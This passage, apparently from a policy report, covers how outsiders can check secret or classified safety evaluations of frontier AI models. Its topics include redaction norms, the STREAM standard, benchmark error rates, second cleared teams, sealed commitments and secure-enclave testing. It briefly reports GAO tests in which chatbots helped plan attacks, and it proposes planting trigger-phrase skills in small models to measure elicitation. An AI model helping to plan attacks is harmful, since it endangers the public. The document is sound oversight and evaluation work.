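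*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fair compromise. The company would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control, publish at least quarterly and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. METR (2026) did something close to this when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and assessed the company's reasons for each kind of redaction.

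*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, as long as there is a deadline. Researchers who find software flaws often allow 90 days. A finding that the company ignored its own safety rules needs no delay, because publishing it doesn't help an attacker.

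### The STREAM standard

An evaluator who is free to publish still has to decide what readers need. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed guide for chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's results, the human or other comparison, and the interpretation.

Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. For uncertainty, for example, a report gets half a point if it gives a confidence interval or similar measure, and the full point if it also states how many times the testers ran the test.

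A developer loses no points for withholding hazardous details if the report includes an independent body's statement about them. McCaslin and colleagues also show how to redact a sample question. Their invented example hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but gives the length of the missing steps (about 600 words) and the question's difficulty (roughly average), so readers learn what kind of answer the test requires without seeing the answer.

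STREAM covers only question sets and similar benchmarks, so red-teaming and uplift studies need further rules. It also measures only how well a test is reported, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it honestly and get full marks. Such a report is still useful, because readers could see that the test was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for its best-described test. By the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None gave a sample question or stated what result would have changed the company's conclusion. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and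 companies may have improved their reporting since.

Details missing from a report can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, using an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. In the format that SecureBio recommends, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed.

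### The least a release should contain

A team with no time for 28 criteria can still publish a useful result in eight lines. The numbers here are invented.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release version of 3 March, which the developer trained for two more weeks before launch |
| Access | Nine days with a version that doesn't refuse, filters off, web search on |
| Items and attempts | 120 private virology questions, 10 attempts at each |
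| Result and uncertainty | 61% correct, with a 95% range of 52% to 70% |
| Baseline | 14 virologists with web access averaged 56% on the same questions |
| Graders | A second AI model, which agreed with two independent virologists on 92% of a sample of 200 answers |
| Threshold | Chosen before the test: an average above the virologists' leads to stronger filters |
| What is missing | The testers withheld the questions and answers to prevent misuse, and the developer withheld training details as trade secrets. A government institute read both and found that neither changes the result |

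Readers need both the number of questions and the number of attempts, because asking the same question ten times doesn't give the information of ten different questions. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% range is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 120 questions and a score of 61%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. If the testers wrongly counted all 1,200 answers as independent, the margin would shrink to about 3 points, for a range of 58% to 64%. The model would then seem clearly better than the virologists, treating their 56% as exact. The wider range includes 56%, so the model's lead could be luck. The correct range is between the two, and close to the wider one if the model tends to get the same questions right every time.

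The graders' line should also name the outside testers where possible. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, which makes it hard to judge their independence.

None of these lines would help anyone grow a virus. The testers may still have to withhold the score until the developer has fixed a broken safeguard, and for a classified nuclear evaluation they might be allowed to publish only an overall level of concern instead of the score. They could publish most of the other lines.

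A bad release might read, "Our model underwent rigorous testing with government experts and passed." This could be true even if the testers could test only a version that refused every question, or if they asked just ten questions, once each. The developer could also have picked the pass mark after seeing the score. If the government testers can't publish, as happened at CAISI, the public has only the developer's statement.

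A developer short of space could write this instead: "Outside testers put 120 private virology questions, ten times each, to a pre-release version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It scored 61% (range 52–70%), while 14 virologists scored 56%, so we strengthened our filters. The testers withheld the questions, and we withheld details of training."

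## Checking results that outsiders cannot see

A release can include every detail requested in the last section and still be wrong. Readers of an ordinary scientific paper can review the method, repeat the experiment, or accept the data and challenge the conclusion. Secrecy can block any of these checks without blocking the others. For instance, outsiders cannot read the questions in a private benchmark, but its owner can still run it on any model they ask about.

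| Mistake | Example | Check most likely to catch it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | The reference answer is wrong | Review of the method | Questions and reference answers |
| Lenient grading | A vague reply earns full marks | Review, or repetition with other graders | A sample of replies |
| Weak elicitation | Testers ask once, without tools | Repetition by another team | The same model |
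| Badly placed threshold | The danger level is far above what an amateur would need | Challenge to the conclusion | The score, the threshold and the reason for choosing it |

The last check requires the least access to secret information, because someone who has never seen any of the questions can still argue that a model becomes dangerous well before it matches an expert.

The worst mistakes in a safety test are those that make a model look weaker than it is. Suppose a test flags a model as dangerous if it scores 85% or more, but 20 of the 100 reference answers are wrong. A model that answered every question correctly would score 80% and would not be flagged.

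### How common the mistakes are

Even careful public benchmarks contain many faulty items. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. For each one, a model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which must pass automatic tests that the model never sees. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, then discarded the bad ones.

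OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of the benchmark, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of the problems were flawed. For 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. For another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

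The error rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. But of the 138 problems it chose, about 82 had errors. These make up 16% of the full 500, and three reviewers had already approved each of them.

OpenAI also found that memorisation inflated scores. All the leading models it tested had memorised at least some of the problems or their solutions, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Scores on this benchmark were therefore distorted in both directions, and nobody could tell from a score which effect was larger.

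Private tests also contain faulty items. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 problems in its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, private. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

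The corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, according to Digital Applied's company blog post *FrontierMath v2* (2026). A stable ranking is useful for choosing between two models, but it does little to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which depends on the score itself.

The owner of a closed test can therefore correct it if they look for mistakes. The owner of a classified test could copy Epoch's approach by having a model on the isolated network read every question and flag the doubtful ones for cleared specialists. This would cost far less than a second round of testing, so it seems a good place to start.

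### A second cleared team

Weak elicitation is harder to find by reading, so the best check is for other people to test the same model. The US nuclear weapons laboratories have long checked each other in a similar way. The government founded Lawrence Livermore in 1952 partly to give Los Alamos a competitor, and scientists at each laboratory review the other's warhead assessments.

A second AI testing team should get the same model and the same description of the threat as the first team, but not the first team's prompts or scores. If each team has a 60% chance of drawing out an ability that the model has, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two independent teams will succeed. Two teams that share their prompts and tools might do little better than one.

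The second team can also mark a sample of the first team's transcripts without seeing the original marks. Simple agreement between graders is a poor measure of how reliable they are. Suppose two graders agree on 90% of replies, and each marks 10% of them as dangerous. They would agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

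κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these graders are much less consistent than a reader would assume from "90% agreement". The team could publish the kappa without revealing any replies.

The TRAINS taskforce already includes some of the people the United States would need for one agency to check another's results. But agencies that design a test together share its mistakes, and the public record doesn't show that one agency has independently repeated another's test. Both agencies would also work for the same government, so outsiders would have to trust that it wants to find its own errors.

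Repeating every test would roughly double the cleared staff and secure computing needed. A less demanding policy would be to repeat only the tests with results close to the threshold, plus a few chosen at random after the first team has finished. The first team would then have a reason to be careful with every test.

### Panels of cleared scientists

A government can also ask cleared scientists who don't work for it full time to check results. The best-known American group of this kind is JASON, which dates from around 1960. Its few dozen members, mostly university professors, spend part of each summer studying technical questions for government agencies, many of them classified. The group chooses its own members, so an agency can't just fill it with people it favors.

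In 2006 JASON reviewed the weapons laboratories' research on how plutonium ages inside a warhead. Earlier estimates had put the minimum life of the plutonium parts at 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that most types would last at least a century, and an unclassified summary of its findings became public. An outside opinion was valuable because the laboratories had a stake in the answer, which affected how soon the country would need to make replacements.

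A panel like this can review a method and challenge a conclusion, but it rarely has the time or equipment to repeat an experiment. Its summer schedule would also not work for a model that a company lends for 30 days. The panel would be more useful for reviewing the benchmark once a year, including the questions, the marking and the reasons for the threshold.

Outsiders would have to trust both the panel's members and the agency that chooses the question and pays for the answer. The agency could also stop paying, as the Defense Department did in 2019 when it ended its main contract for JASON. NNSA stepped in to keep the group going. An AI panel would also need people who had recently tested advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that make those models.

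### Legislators and auditors

Members of Congress don't need clearances to see classified information, although their staff do. They can question officials in closed hearings and cut a programme's budget, but few could tell whether a test had been graded too generously. Inspectors general, who oversee government agencies from within, can read internal files and check whether testers followed their own procedures. But their independence is limited. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the Defense and Energy Departments.

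Congress has received little information it could use to check test results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the June 2026 order for requiring no unclassified summary for Congress and giving GAO no role. GAO can still investigate when Congress asks, but intelligence agencies have often been reluctant to give it access.

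GAO's secret tests of four chatbots show how people can dispute a result when they can't see the whole method. When GAO gave the companies a chance to respond, Anthropic pointed out that the tests had too few trials for statistical significance and captured a single point in time. GAO agreed, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). OpenAI asked which details had come from its model, a fair question because GAO's investigators had added outside sources and their own experience to the attack plans. GAO referred to its published method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack.

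Some disagreements remained. Anthropic also said it couldn't verify the results, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026). The same article says GAO's experts and site visits found errors in the plans, such as wrongly drawn roads. Even so, readers reached a narrower and more accurate conclusion than they would have from GAO alone. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold a hearing on AI risks early in the new Congress, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

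### Independent assessors for the NSA's benchmark

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for checking the government's classified cyber benchmark. Liu objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint government-sponsored research centres, known as FFRDCs, as third-party assessors. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

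Liu suggests four centres to assess developers' models: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure premises and technical staff, so they could start sooner than a new organisation. Their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from those developers. Liu accepts that another step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

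The plan deals well with the centres' independence from AI companies, but less well with their independence from the government. All four have defence sponsors, and the Center for Communications and Computing works for the NSA. A centre may hesitate to tell its sponsor that the sponsor's threshold is wrong. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might also keep these centres from testing Claude.

A centre with a civilian sponsor would avoid some of these problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department, whose tasks would include measuring and evaluating AI models. A new centre would take longer to set up, since it would need staff, premises and clearances. Until then, the government could use an existing centre but let it send its findings to the congressional committees and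 the NSA at the same time.

### A public test beside the secret one

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests borrowing an idea from export controls. For decades, the export rules included published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, that companies could use to check whether a product was covered. The government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy would similarly keep AI red-teaming benchmarks secret but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

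Such a screen could also help outsiders judge the secret test, if officials ran both on the same models and published how often they agreed. Suppose they tried 20 models. The public test flagged eight, seven of which also crossed the secret threshold, and none of the other 12 did. Twelve models are too few to show that the screen is reliable, because the true share of unflagged models that cross the secret threshold could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

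If a model did well on the public test and badly on the secret one, cleared staff would have a reason to look for faulty questions or weak elicitation. Outsiders would have to trust officials to report the comparison honestly. Officials would also need to repeat it with new questions, because developers would soon train their models for the public test, and the earlier relationship between the two sets of scores would no longer hold.

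### Sealing the plan before the test

A team that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can reach whatever conclusion it likes. Companies can also choose which score to publish. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found one leading developer had tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the best-scoring one.

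A sealed commitment lets a team prove later that it had fixed its plan in advance, without showing the plan to anyone beforehand. The team writes down the questions, marking rules, number of attempts and threshold. It adds a long random number, r, and calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole file with a standard function, H:

C = H(plan, r)

The team publishes C before the test. Afterwards it gives the plan and the random number r to an examiner, who uses them to recalculate C. If the result matches the published C, the plan hasn't changed. The random number prevents people from using C to check guesses about the plan. Without it, someone who knew everything in the plan except a whole-number threshold between 1% and 100% could try all 100 values and see which one produced C.

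The team can also seal each question separately and let the examiner open only some of them. For example, a public lottery could pick ten questions from a test of 150 for the examiner to read, leaving the other 140 sealed. If 30 of the 150 were faulty, there would be about a 90% chance that the ten included at least one faulty question.

Sealing a research plan by publishing a cryptographic hash of it takes almost no effort, though a classified team would need permission to publish even a meaningless-looking string. Readers don't have to trust the team about when it wrote the plan, but they do have to trust the examiner about what it says. Sealing a plan also doesn't make it a good one. A team could seal five different plans and later open the most convenient one, so a public register should list every sealed plan and the team should have to account for all of them.

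### Testing a model without exchanging secrets

A test owner may not want to show a developer its questions, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model's weights. Confidential computing offers a way to run the test without either side revealing its secrets to the other. Both send them to a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

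Trask and colleagues explain that, during manufacture, the chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to produce a private signing key. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.

A test then goes roughly like this:

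1. One side rents a suitable computer and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off later but has no other special powers.
2. The enclave takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, up to the program that will run the test. It signs a report containing all these fingerprints.
3. Each side requests a report and includes a random number of its own in the request. The number comes back in the report, which shows that the report is new. Each side then compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If the software's code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can calculate the right fingerprints independently.
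4. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. This lets each side set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that particular enclave.
5. Each side uploads its secret files and its code, and reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. The enclave puts the questions to the model, sends out the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the memory key.

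The code in step 5 may contain trade secrets. A developer can hide parts of it if the software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester doesn't learn how the developer combined the functions, but knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions.

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that coordinates these steps. It first tried the idea with the UK institute and Anthropic in 2024, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation and approving it, even though they were all on the same call.

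In August 2026, Google announced the first tests with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google couldn't see the model's responses either. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots are evidence about the process but not about Gemini's safety.

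The pilots also required more trust in Google than the announcement suggests. The usual guarantee assumes that the cloud company and the chip maker won't conspire against the user, but here the cloud company also owned the model. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report, and that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint. Some of the model's code was too hard to rewrite with open functions, so AVERI had to accept code it couldn't inspect. There is no sign that Google abused this trust, but a sceptical tester would prefer to use another company's cloud.

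Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract signing keys from up-to-date Intel enclaves. Anyone with such a key can forge the report in step 3. Chip makers generally don't promise to protect against physical attacks, and the people who work in the data centre are best placed to carry them out.

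CAISI's March 2026 research agreement with OpenMined may improve the method. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work extends to material kept confidential for national security reasons and is meant to inform voluntary standards. However, NIST's examples are effects on the workforce and productivity, and no results seem to be public yet. For classified work, the government would still have to approve the computers, because encryption alone doesn't make it lawful to put classified data on a commercial cloud. But an enclave on an approved government system could reassure a developer that officials wouldn't keep a copy of its weights.

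A perfect enclave would prove only that a certain program ran on certain files. The questions could still be faulty, the grading lenient or the threshold too high. Faulty questions might even go unnoticed for longer in a double-blind test. OpenAI found the problems in SWE-bench Verified by studying questions that its model kept failing, but a developer in a double-blind test can't read the questions, so the tester has to find the faults alone.

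Joint approval could also weaken elicitation, because testers usually revise their approach many times after seeing what went wrong. If every revision needed another 28 minutes of joint approval, approving 100 revisions would take about 47 hours. The two sides could avoid much of this delay by approving a program that lets the tester change the prompts freely.

A developer could also release a different model from the one it submitted for testing. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public register, so that users can check that the model answering them is the one tested in the enclave. The prototype used Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. A developer of a closed model would have to run its public service in a way that allowed such checks, which is a bigger commitment than lending a model for one test.

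### What uncleared researchers can contribute

Much of a secret test relies on methods that anyone can study. In February 2026, NIST (2026) mentioned that CAISI had asked for public comment on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. Statisticians don't need a security clearance to find a bad formula in such a draft.

Outside researchers could also measure how well a cleared team elicits hidden skills. They could train ten small models, each with a harmless hidden skill, such as translating an invented language only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The cleared team would then look for the skills using its usual procedure. If it found only four of the ten, its failure to find a dangerous ability in a real model would be weak evidence that the model has none. The researchers could publish the result without seeing any classified prompts. Real abilities may be easier or harder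 to find than planted ones, so the exercise would work better for comparing teams than for estimating how much a team has missed.

Someone could also use public benchmarks to develop an automated reviewer that finds faulty questions. After counting how many known errors it catches, they could give it to a laboratory to run privately.

Outsiders have more to offer if the government knows less than its secrecy suggests. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody has a reliable way to judge AI safety yet, so officials aren't hiding one, and that the private sector has studied the subject much more than the government has. The argument is plausible for methods of testing models, but less so for nuclear weapons or foreign hackers, where agencies have information that outsiders lack.

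Outsiders can challenge the threshold more directly than any other part of a secret test. Deciding how much extra help for an attacker is too much involves a judgement about acceptable risk, and weapons designers have no special authority over that judgement. An agency could describe its threshold in words, invite objections, and publish its replies, including which suggestions it rejected and why. If a reason is classified, the agency could say so and let a cleared panel check that the classified information justifies its reply.
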